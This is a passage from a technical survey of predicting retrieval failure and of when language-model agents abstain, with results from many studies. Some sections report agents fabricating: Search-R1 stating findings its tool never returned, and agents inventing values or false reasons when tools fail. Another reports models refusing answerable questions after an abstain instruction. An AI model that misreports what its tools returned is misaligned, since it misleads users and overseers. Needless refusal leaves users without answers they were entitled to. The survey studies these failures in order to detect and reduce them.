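|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80, 0.76, 0.72 | 0.64, 0.60, 0.56 |
| New | 0.55, 0.51, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.31 |

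The AUROC is 1 on each collection because every success scores above every failure. But all six searches on the new collection score below the threshold of 0.68, so the system rejects them all. If the scores had risen by 0.25 instead, it would have accepted every failure. A threshold of 0.43 would separate the successes from the failures on the new collection, but the developer needs judged searches from that collection to find it.

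No single threshold suits both collections, because every success on the new one scores lower than every failure on the old one. Across all twelve searches, the predictor scores the success above the failure in 27 of the 36 success-failure pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. This example is mild because every score shifted by the same amount. A real change may shift some scores more than others, which also damages the ranking, and a new threshold can't repair that.

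A threshold is more likely to survive a change if the predictor's values have a fixed meaning. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the searches it scores at 0.7 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a predictor is from this. It sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between predicted and actual quality:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |actual(b) − predicted(b)|

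where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. AUROC and rank correlation ignore this gap. A predictor that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49 has a perfect AUROC and poor calibration.

*Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both properties for language models that rerank 100 BM25 passages. One of the methods it tests is QPP-GenRE, the predictor based on passage labels. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), QPP-GenRE's predictions of precision in the top ten had a Spearman's ρ of 0.44 and an ECE of 0.50. With Qwen2.5 (7 billion), the ρ was 0.40 and the ECE 0.15. The two models ranked queries about equally well, but a threshold chosen for one would probably be badly wrong for the other. QPP-GenRE labels too many irrelevant passages as relevant, and how many depends on the model, so a predicted precision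 of 0.6 is hard to interpret, although a prediction of 0 is easy to.

The researchers also had each model rank the passages 20 more times with some randomness and measured how much the top-ten lists agreed. This gave an ECE between 0.16 and 0.17 for all four models, although it ranked queries less well than QPP-GenRE for three of them. Asking the model for its confidence worked badly, since it usually gave a figure above 0.8.

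### From word matching to neural retrieval

*Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2023) tests 19 predictors on seven word-matching and seven neural retrievers. The table shows Pearson's r between some of these predictors and the quality of the top ten results. The news columns cover the 249 Robust topics, and the Bing columns cover 43 questions from the 2019 deep learning track. TAS-B is an ordinary dense retriever, while ColBERTv2 keeps a separate embedding for each word or word piece.

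| Predictor | News: BM25 | News: TAS-B | News: ColBERTv2 | Bing: BM25 | Bing: TAS-B | Bing: ColBERTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IDF | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| NQC | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| WIG | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| BERT-QPP (cross-encoder) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

On the news topics, predictors based on word statistics became nearly useless with neural retrievers, but post-retrieval predictors still worked fairly well. On the Bing questions, almost every predictor did worse with neural retrievers. The average correlation over all predictors was 0.38 for word-matching retrievers and 0.13 for neural ones. There were only 43 questions, so these averages are more reliable than any single figure.

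The neural retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, the source of the Bing questions, but not on the news collection. Faggioli and colleagues suggest that a retriever that has learned a collection relies less on shared words, which most of the predictors measure. To test this, they used SPLADE, a neural retriever that represents each text as a weighted list of words, including related words that don't occur in it. With a version that used 55 words per document instead of 204, WIG's correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.42. Most of the other predictors improved slightly, but NQC's correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.31. If the explanation is right, a company that trains a retriever on its own documents may get better results, but the predictors may be less reliable at detecting when retrieval has failed.

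BERT-QPP's failure is surprising because it reads the text and was trained separately for each retriever. It may have failed because it reads only the top passage. The neural retrievers did much better than BM25 on these questions, so their top passage was probably relevant more often, which left fewer differences between questions for BERT-QPP to detect.

Even the sign of a correlation can change. For a simple dense retriever that the researchers had trained themselves, the correlation on the news topics was 0.63 for WIG and −0.25 for NQC. A developer who switched to that retriever and kept NQC would tend to warn users about the better searches.

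The researchers describe NQC, SMV and WIG as using word-based scores for the retrieved documents. Part of the loss may therefore come from applying such scores to a dense neural retriever, which can find a good passage that shares few words with the query.

### What a re-ranker does to the spread of scores

Datta, Ganguly and colleagues (2022), in *A Relative Information Gain-based Query Performance Prediction Framework with Generated Query Variants*, used the neural models' own scores and still found that prediction was less accurate. On news topics, NQC's correlation with average precision was 0.51 for a word-matching retriever and 0.42 after DRMM, an early neural re-ranker, reordered its results. On questions from the deep learning track, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30 with the original ColBERT.

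They attribute this to the last step of a neural ranker, which squeezes scores into a short interval, such as −1 to 1. When they reversed that step to spread the scores out again, NQC's correlation with DRMM on news fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41. A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because dividing every score by ten would also divide every standard deviation by ten and leave the order of the queries unchanged.

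An idealised case shows a deeper problem. Suppose a re-ranker gives every relevant passage 0.99 and every irrelevant one 0.01. If a share p of the list is relevant, the standard deviation is

σ = 0.98 · √(p(1 − p))

| Relevant passages in the top ten | Standard deviation | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 |

The spread of scores here is widest when half the list is relevant and is the same for a perfect list as for a useless one, which contradicts NQC's assumption that a wider spread means a better search. The top score is enough to distinguish the useless list from the others. Real re-rankers give less extreme scores, but they approach this pattern as they get better at separating relevant from irrelevant passages.

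Some software reports the logarithm of the probability instead, which can make NQC higher when retrieval is worse. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 for relevant passages become −0.11 and −0.01, while probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001 for irrelevant ones become −3.0 and −9.2. The scores in a list of irrelevant passages can then have a much wider spread than those in a list of relevant ones. This might be why NQC correlated negatively with answer quality when Tian and colleagues used it with MonoT5.

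### Predictors built for neural rankers

Zendel, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-Based Query Performance Prediction for Neural Information Retrieval Systems*, replace the standard deviation with entropy. They convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and measure how evenly the probability is spread:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), H = −Σ P(i) · ln P(i)

The entropy H is 0 if one document has all the probability and ln k if all k documents have equal probability, so low entropy predicts a good search. On the Robust collection, entropy predicted search quality about as well as the standard deviation for a word-matching retriever and better for a neural re-ranker. It was also less sensitive to the length of the list, although it worked best with around 400 results or more, far more than most agents receive.

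Entropy can't distinguish ten good passages from ten bad ones either, because equal scores give the maximum entropy whether they are high or low. But an entropy threshold does stay valid when a new retriever adds the same amount to every passage's score, since the entropy doesn't change. The old threshold is wrong if the new retriever doubles every score, because that lowers the entropy.

Datta and colleagues compare the predictor's value for a query with its values for about ten variants, generated automatically by replacing most of the query's words with related ones. For example, "Ireland peace talks" might become "peace talks operation". A large difference between the original and its variants helps show how specific the original is. On news topics with DRMM, this method raised the best correlation from 0.50 to 0.65, close to the 0.67 it achieved with the word-matching retriever. With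 ColBERT, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.43. Each variant needs its own search and reranking. Real queries may work better than generated ones, since *Revisiting Query Variants* (2025) reports that variants retrieved from a training set improved prediction for MonoT5 by around 20% over generated variants.

*Towards Query Performance Prediction* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar a query is to the retriever's training queries. This similarity is one of the few signals aimed directly at unfamiliar queries, on which the retriever may do badly. Measuring it requires the training queries, which the makers of commercial retrievers rarely publish.

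### A Czech nuclear regulator's documents

In *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, Veselý (2026) built a predictor called GeneralQPP for an assistant that answers questions about the rules of SÚJB, the Czech nuclear safety office. GeneralQPP is a small classifier with 24 inputs. Fifteen describe the shape of the retriever's scores, such as the gap between the first and tenth. Five describe the query's text, such as its length and whether it contains a digit, and four summarise the query's similarity to the whole corpus. The classifier doesn't read the retrieved pages.

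The corpus had 517 page images from five decrees, and GPT-4o wrote 1,510 questions. Of these, 510 were direct questions about a page, 500 were rewordings, and 500 were what Veselý calls adversarial. The adversarial questions had no answer in the corpus, but they involved no planted false pages or attacks on the retriever. They asked, for example, about a decree or procedure that the corpus lacked, or about a connection between two concepts that appears nowhere in the documents. In the terms used here, they test for missing evidence.

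Veselý also tested the predictor on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark with 14,514 queries about documents from eight fields, including physics, energy and finance. A search counted as a success if at least one of the top ten pages could answer the question by itself. The table shows the AUROC for each signal. The judge is a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters that reads the retrieved pages.

| Signal | SÚJB: search succeeded | SÚJB: answerable or out of scope | ViDoRe: search succeeded |
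|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.545 | 0.489 | 0.593 |
| GeneralQPP | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judge | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.649 |
| GeneralQPP and judge | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.863 |

The combination of GeneralQPP and the judge has the highest figures in the two SÚJB columns, 0.931 and 0.970, but takes 6.3 seconds per query because of the judge. GeneralQPP alone takes 2 milliseconds. Veselý set each threshold to accept 90% of the direct questions. Of 100 out-of-scope questions, GeneralQPP then accepted 12, the judge 28 and the combination 6. The judge tended to accept pages that were about nuclear regulation but didn't answer the question. GeneralQPP relied on how flat the scores were. The top score separated out-of-scope from answerable questions no better than chance.

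These results are weaker for ordinary search failures. Of the 128 failed searches in the SÚJB test set, 100 were for out-of-scope questions. In the other 28, the page existed but the retriever missed it. Among answerable questions only, AUROC was 0.734 for GeneralQPP and 0.759 for the combination. Both would be much less useful for deciding whether to reword a query or give up than the overall figure of 0.931 suggests.

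The out-of-scope questions may also have been easy to recognise by their wording. GPT-4o wrote them from four recipes, and the classifier was trained on other questions from the same recipes. For example, a question that cites a missing decree will often contain a number, and one of the classifier's inputs is whether the question contains a digit. Testing the classifier with only the five query features would show how much of the AUROC comes from the search results.

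### Moving the predictor to another field

For ViDoRe, Veselý trained a separate classifier for each field on about 1,300 to 1,750 judged queries. When he trained on seven fields and tested on the eighth, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706.

He then searched for the features that transferred best. The search kept 13 features and raised the AUROC to 0.719, but he warns that this figure is optimistic because he chose the features using the same test. The search dropped all four features that summarise the whole corpus, which he had included to help the predictor cope with new collections.

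Two of Veselý's results suggest that a threshold chosen on one collection would work badly on another, though he didn't test this. A single classifier trained on all eight fields had an AUROC of 0.771 when he ranked all the test queries together, well below the average of 0.856 for separate classifiers tested within each field. He attributes the gap partly to queries from different fields ending up in the wrong order, as in the invented example with two collections, and partly to the single classifier being less specialised.

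The judge's raw scores on ViDoRe also had an ECE of 0.249. Fitting a curve to judged examples reduced this to 0.041, but the AUROC stayed at 0.649 because the curve changed the scores without changing their order. Recalibration can therefore make a weak signal's scores more accurate as probabilities, but it can't make the signal better at detecting failures.

### A guarantee for answerable questions only

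Veselý also tested conformal prediction, a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For each calibration question, he recorded the similarity score of the page that answers it. With 250 such questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 226th highest of these scores. For a new question, the system keeps every page that scores above the threshold, and the right page will be among them at least 90% of the time on average.

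The guarantee held almost exactly in the tests, but the higher targets required keeping many pages. The median number kept was 8 for a target of 80%, 27 for 90% and 106 for 95%, so an agent that reads ten pages couldn't use the higher two targets.

The study left out all 500 out-of-scope questions because they have no correct page. It therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly keep pages for a question it can't answer, which is what matters most for abstention. The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, so if the corpus or the users change, it no longer holds until the developer recalibrates.

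### Simple facts and questions with several steps

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina et al., 2025) compared 27 measures of a model's uncertainty as signals for when to search. Llama 3.1 8B first answered from memory, and the system searched if the answer looked uncertain. These signals predict whether the model knows the answer, so they can't detect a failed search, but the study shows how a signal behaves when the questions change.

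The table gives the AUROC for detecting whether the closed-book answer was correct. Mean entropy averages the model's uncertainty over the words of its answer. SeaKR uses the model's internal states, and AdaptiveRAG uses a separate classifier that takes the question as input. Answering questions in the last three sets usually takes several facts.

| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
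|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

SeaKR was the best of the three on simple questions, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it was worse than guessing. No threshold could fix that, because the ranking had reversed. AdaptiveRAG did better on questions with several steps. Mean entropy never scored far above 0.7, but it worked to some extent on all six sets, which makes it a safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask.

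The researchers then trained a classifier on each question set and tested it on all the others, using five of the measures. Each classifier received a single uncertainty value, so it acted much like a threshold. The accuracy of the final answers usually fell by less than 4%. The decisions about whether the model knew the answer got worse more often, sometimes by a lot, and the system tended to search more than it needed to.

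A threshold can fail on a new question set even if the uncertainty values mean the same thing there. The model answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory but only 11% of MuSiQue questions, so a threshold that suits one set is likely to be too strict or too lenient for the other. These errors had little effect on the final answers because an unnecessary search does little harm. They would do more harm in a system that used the signal to abstain, because an unnecessary abstention loses the answer.

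The study also included 1,659 questions from users of a commercial system. The same five measures triggered a search for between 1% and 99% of these questions, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Always searching gave answers with an average usefulness of 0.74 out of 1, and none of the five measures did better.

Conversations add another difficulty, because a question like "how old is he?" depends on what came before. *PQPP* (2024) summarises earlier work on conversational search as showing that trained predictors do better with plenty of training data, while untrained ones can still work well for dense retrieval. An agent that writes complete queries avoids part of this problem, but its predictor then depends on the agent understanding the conversation.

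Veselý again provides the closest evidence on a change of language, because his reworded questions included 166 that crossed between Czech and English. He reports results for the rewordings as a group, so the average could hide a weakness on the cross-language questions. He leaves a systematic test across languages to future work.

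## Experiments that take the evidence away

Researchers can check whether the passages contain the answer before looking at what the model wrote, or they can remove the answer from the passages. Either way, they know which searches failed, which they couldn't tell from answer quality alone. They can then count how often the model abstains when the search failed and how often it over-abstains, meaning it refuses a question that the passages do answer. They need both counts because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first.

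### A definition and an automatic rater

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without using the right answer. Passages are sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. Passages stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York are insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes them sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages count as insufficient.

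A running system can apply this definition because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a false passage, such as one that gives the wrong birthplace, can count as sufficient if nothing contradicts it, because it still provides a plausible answer. A sufficiency check therefore tests for missing evidence but offers little protection against misleading evidence.

To automate the check, the researchers had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages, then gave the same pairs to several models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with 93% of the labels, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 87% to 96%. A simpler method, which searches the passages for the known right answer, agreed with 81%, but a running system doesn't have that answer.

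### Poor passages compared with none

Models abstained less when they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because many of the passages did contain the answer. The table shows, as percentages, what five models did with the hand-labelled pairs.

| Model | Sufficient: abstains | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstains | Insufficient: wrong |
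|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 14 | 50 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13 | 62 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 3 | 54 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 18 | 73 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 25 | 56 | 35 |

In the best-known result from this work, wrong answers rise from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Chen and colleagues quote this result without naming a model, but Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give it for Gemma alone. The two rates are also not fully comparable, because in the charts of Joren and colleagues the rate without passages covers a whole question set, while the other covers only the questions with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

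Giving Mistral 7B passages lowered its share of wrong answers from 64% to 59% on MuSiQue (a set of questions that need several facts) and from 60% to 44% on HotpotQA. These figures include questions with sufficient passages, so they don't contradict the result for Gemma. Mistral also seldom abstained without passages, so its abstention rate had less room to fall.

On the larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. They knew some answers already, guessed others, and sometimes found a fact in the passages that completed what they knew. A system that abstained on every insufficient result would lose these answers. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression and compared this with using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. The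 gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the most cautious settings, but on MuSiQue the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression.

Removing evidence from an agent's search results can also make it fail questions it would have answered correctly without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) blocked documents that supported the correct answer and found that every model did worse with search than without it. All scores fell below 10%, even though a question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. Blocking only the supporting documents leaves any that support a wrong answer, so this test probably mixes the effects of missing and misleading evidence.

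### Twelve models told to say "unanswerable"

The obvious remedy is to tell models to abstain. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Depending on the model, 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence still got an answer. The table shows seven of the models.

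| Model | Answers despite insufficient evidence | Refuses despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

A low figure in the first column doesn't by itself show that a model can detect missing evidence. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of the unsupported questions than Mistral-7B, but it also refused almost four times as many of the supported ones. Phi-4 separated the two groups best but still refused nearly one supported question in five. Models can instead be trained to abstain, but the researchers argue that this mostly teaches them which facts they remember.

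### Three ways to build a test pair

To measure whether a method can detect insufficient evidence, Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases that are as similar as possible, except that the passages answer the question in only one of them. In their *Parasite* example, deletion removes the passage with the director's birth year. Substitution replaces it with a related passage that lacks the year. A question swap keeps the original passages but asks where he was born.

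They score a method by pairwise accuracy, which is AUROC calculated only within these matched pairs, so 0.5 is still guessing.

Each construction can reveal the answer. Deletion makes the evidence set smaller, so a method could succeed by counting passages. Chen and colleagues therefore took their deletion pairs from NeoQA, a collection of questions about invented news events with evidence sets of one to 120 passages. Counting passages scores only 0.563 on NeoQA, compared with 0.891 on IIRC, whose questions and evidence they used as supplied.

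Question swaps can be even more misleading. On SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the researchers measured the share of a question's words that appeared in the passage. This measure separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, but the score fell to 0.573 against the dataset's own unanswerable questions, which people wrote about the same passage.

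This matters for statistical predictors such as MaxScore, WIG and NQC, because the BM25 scores they summarise also depend on shared words. Chen and colleagues didn't test these predictors, and the distribution of scores across a whole list may contain information that one passage's overlap does not. Still, their result suggests that these predictors should catch off-topic results easily and do much worse when the passages are on topic but lack the answer. This may partly explain why a predictor based on BM25 scores caught so few failures when Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the answers from an index.

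It is also a reason to ask how any published test produced its failures. On HotpotQA, the substitute passages tended to share few rare words with the question, and a simple measure of rare-word coverage in the worst-matching passage scored 0.941. The score dropped to 0.510 when the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sides of the comparison. On IIRC the same measure scored 0.248, well below chance, probably because the sufficient sets were larger and so more likely to include a poor match.

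### RINSE and its three readers

Chen and colleagues then built a scorer called RINSE (Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence), which uses only the question and the passages. It combines three small models, or readers:

- The content reader splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match to each piece, using rare-word overlap and a small cross-encoder. It gives a low score if part of the question has no match.
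- The span reader looks for a stretch of text that could be an answer. In each passage it compares the best candidate with the option "no answer", and it keeps the largest margin.
- The latent reader gives the question and five top passages to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. It reads the model's hidden state and measures how far this points in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training.

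Larger sets tend to get higher raw scores, and the readers use different scales, so RINSE corrects for both before adding the results:

s(q, E) = Σ [h(q, E) − c(|E|) − μ] / σ

Here h is a reader's raw score for question q and evidence E, and c is the score expected for an evidence set of that size. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reader's size-corrected scores on the training data. Each reader has its own c, μ and σ. If the span reader gives ten passages a score of 2.1, and its values are c = 1.3, μ = 0 and σ = 0.4, it contributes 2.0 to the total.

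The table compares pairwise accuracy on six datasets. For each dataset, the researchers fitted the trainable parts of the content and latent readers without using that dataset. Self-RAG's critic is a 7-billion-parameter model that rates each passage's relevance. UPR calculates how probable the question is given a passage. The last three methods use a generated answer.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | IIRC | NeoQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | New Wikipedia text | Average |
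|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.684 | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.973 | 0.837 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.676 | 0.764 | 0.788 | 0.864 | 0.784 |
| Self-RAG's critic | 0.752 | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.746 |
| UPR | 0.699 | 0.541 | 0.699 | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.946 | 0.721 |
| Entailment of the answer | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.551 | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| p(true) | 0.670 | 0.607 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.571 | 0.854 | 0.635 |
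| Semantic entropy | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.589 | 0.562 |

RINSE has the best average, and its lowest score, 0.684 on the near-miss questions in SQuAD 2.0, is higher than any other method's lowest. Self-RAG's critic and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both did better on those questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna, which had to label each set as sufficient or not, and so gave both sets the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs. A graded score might have separated some of them. With a small local model, a written label scored 0.540 and the probability of "yes" scored 0.664, although the prompts also differed.

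On NeoQA, the methods that use a generated answer did little better than guessing. The events are invented, so the model couldn't answer from memory, yet it was about as confident without the evidence as with it. The content reader alone scored 0.799. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented companies and people to rule out memory. It presents 54 questions with the supporting passages and again without them, so a model can't do well overall by refusing every question. No model exceeded 90% overall accuracy.

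Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE on real search results, using the top five passages from BM25 and from the dense retriever E5. They kept 3,149 cases in which one list contained all the supporting passages and the other didn't. RINSE scored 0.813 on average, compared with 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.674 for Self-RAG's critic. This test leaves out questions for which both searches failed, where an agent most needs a warning.

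An agent also has only one list and must compare its score with a fixed threshold, which is harder than choosing the better of two lists. When RINSE was used to decide whether to call the 12 models, they answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient evidence instead of 63.6%. But they also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. If only 50 of 1,000 searches had failed, RINSE would have stopped about 6 unsupported answers and 74 supported ones. It takes only 36.5 milliseconds per question, so the main drawback of using it this way is losing supported answers.

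### Agents with the answer deleted

Chandradevan and colleagues ran agents on 557 questions after deleting the Wikipedia articles that held the answers. With the normal search tool, every agent often gave wrong answers, and 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then changed what the tool returned whenever the answer was missing. The table shows how often two agents abstained.

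| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal passages | 15% | 12% | 16% | 41% |
| Passages with a low-confidence warning | 21% | 16% | 18% | 41% |
| An empty list | 86% | 97% | 25% | 72% |
| An explanation that it found nothing reliable | 91% | 97% | 34% | 80% |
| The explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 95% | 99% | 70% | 92% |

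The warning hardly helped while the irrelevant passages remained visible. A developer with a good predictor would therefore do better to withhold the passages than to label them doubtful, at least with these two agents. Accuracy on answerable questions could not fall in this experiment, because the tool had the correct labels for which questions were unanswerable and never refused the others. A real predictor would make mistakes, so the tool would sometimes refuse answerable questions.

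The explanation had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Their abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they often answered from memory. A system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence had a larger effect. On Natural Questions, it raised Opus's abstention rate from 0.4% to 21.4%, while correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2% and wrong answers only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Nearly all the new refusals replaced correct answers. That may suit a company that requires every answer to rest on its documents, but most users would see it as a loss.

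Search-R1 almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning reported a finding that the tool had never returned. A likely reason, given in *EchoSpec* (2026), is that an exact-match reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score. In that study, training Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method cut its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. Across all the models studied, deleting the main evidence raised abstention rates by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

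Empty results from other kinds of tools seem less dangerous than results that look like data. Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable results with the status "ok". The model invented a value, passed on the faulty one or gave a false reason for declining in 8.1% of cases when the result was empty, 23.3% when the value was corrupted and 45.3% when it was replaced by "[REDACTED]". Requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every result in this benchmark was unusable, so these figures don't measure how often the model would reject good results.

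*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also measured recovery. Across four agents and 2,100 runs with injected faults, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a confident fabrication. A monitor that checked answers against tool outputs reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%. Recoveries rose because the monitor sent agents back to correct their work instead of blocking them.

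### Questions that no search can settle

Some questions have no answer in any collection. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, study agents that keep searching when searching can't help. Half of their 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Some of these are about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

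Ambiguous questions differ from questions with missing evidence because retrieval can succeed. A search for the capital of Georgia may return excellent pages about both Tbilisi and Atlanta. A predictor of retrieval quality would correctly rate that search highly, but the agent should still ask which Georgia the user means.

Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 56% to 69% but lowered average correct abstention from 54% to 48%. Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, but its abstention kept getting worse.

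They also measured the cost of each correct response:

tokens per correctness = Σ (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Most models used the most resources when they answered an unanswerable question, because they searched repeatedly first. A high number of searches is therefore a warning sign here, as it was for Search-R1.

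Abstention depended heavily on what the agent found. Models correctly abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. But only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, since people seldom write about questions with no known answer. Adding ten such documents per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked too low to reach the models.

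Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their average accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. Some models lost more accuracy than the average. For Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction raised abstention by 17.2 points but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

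### Passages that narrow the answer

A passage can come close to the answer without giving it. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may name only the broader family, "hyperlipidemia". They compared such passages with others about the same kind of drug that mention neither the disease nor its family. The models chose among five diseases and "not enough information to tell", and the wrong options were closely related diseases.

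Passages that mentioned neither raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with closed-book answering, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Passages that named the family raised it by only 14.7 points. Slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong. The effect varied by model and was close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

To test the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited 130 passages that named the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease's name with the name of its disease family than when they deleted the sentence. Wrong answers rose by only 5.1 points, so most of the additional answers in this test were correct. The family name is therefore useful evidence, and a rule that always abstained when a passage gave only the family name would lose those correct answers.

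However, the models did not reliably use it in the right cases. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on these passages (AUROC 0.59 to 0.72) than on passages that named the disease (0.73 to 0.87). An instruction to abstain when a passage gives only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those passages. It also raised abstention by 9.1 points on passages that named the exact disease, which reduced correct answers by 6.3 points.

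Whether such a passage is insufficient depends on how specific an answer the user wants. When the researchers removed the options, 17.5% to 45% of answers gave the disease family. That would satisfy many people who asked what lovastatin treats, but a sufficiency check can't determine from the question alone that this user wanted the subtype.

### Questions that the passages partly cover

A user's question may have several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether a foreign degree qualifies, which English score is needed and whether a 70% average is enough. If the reference material covers only two of these, the question as a whole would be labelled "insufficient", and a system that abstained would withhold two good answers.

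Mohammadi scored each part separately in a pilot with 30 cases. When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding a sentence that told them to use only the material and to say which parts it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that sentence, Claude Haiku withheld no covered parts, but the share Llama withheld rose from 1% to 7%. Mohammadi notes that this agrees with GRAB-RAG, another test of small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing.

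These rates are far better than those of the 12 models that had to say "unanswerable", perhaps because the instruction let the models answer the parts they could. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly accepts a partial result when a necessary tool keeps failing, as long as the agent clearly labels what it couldn't verify.

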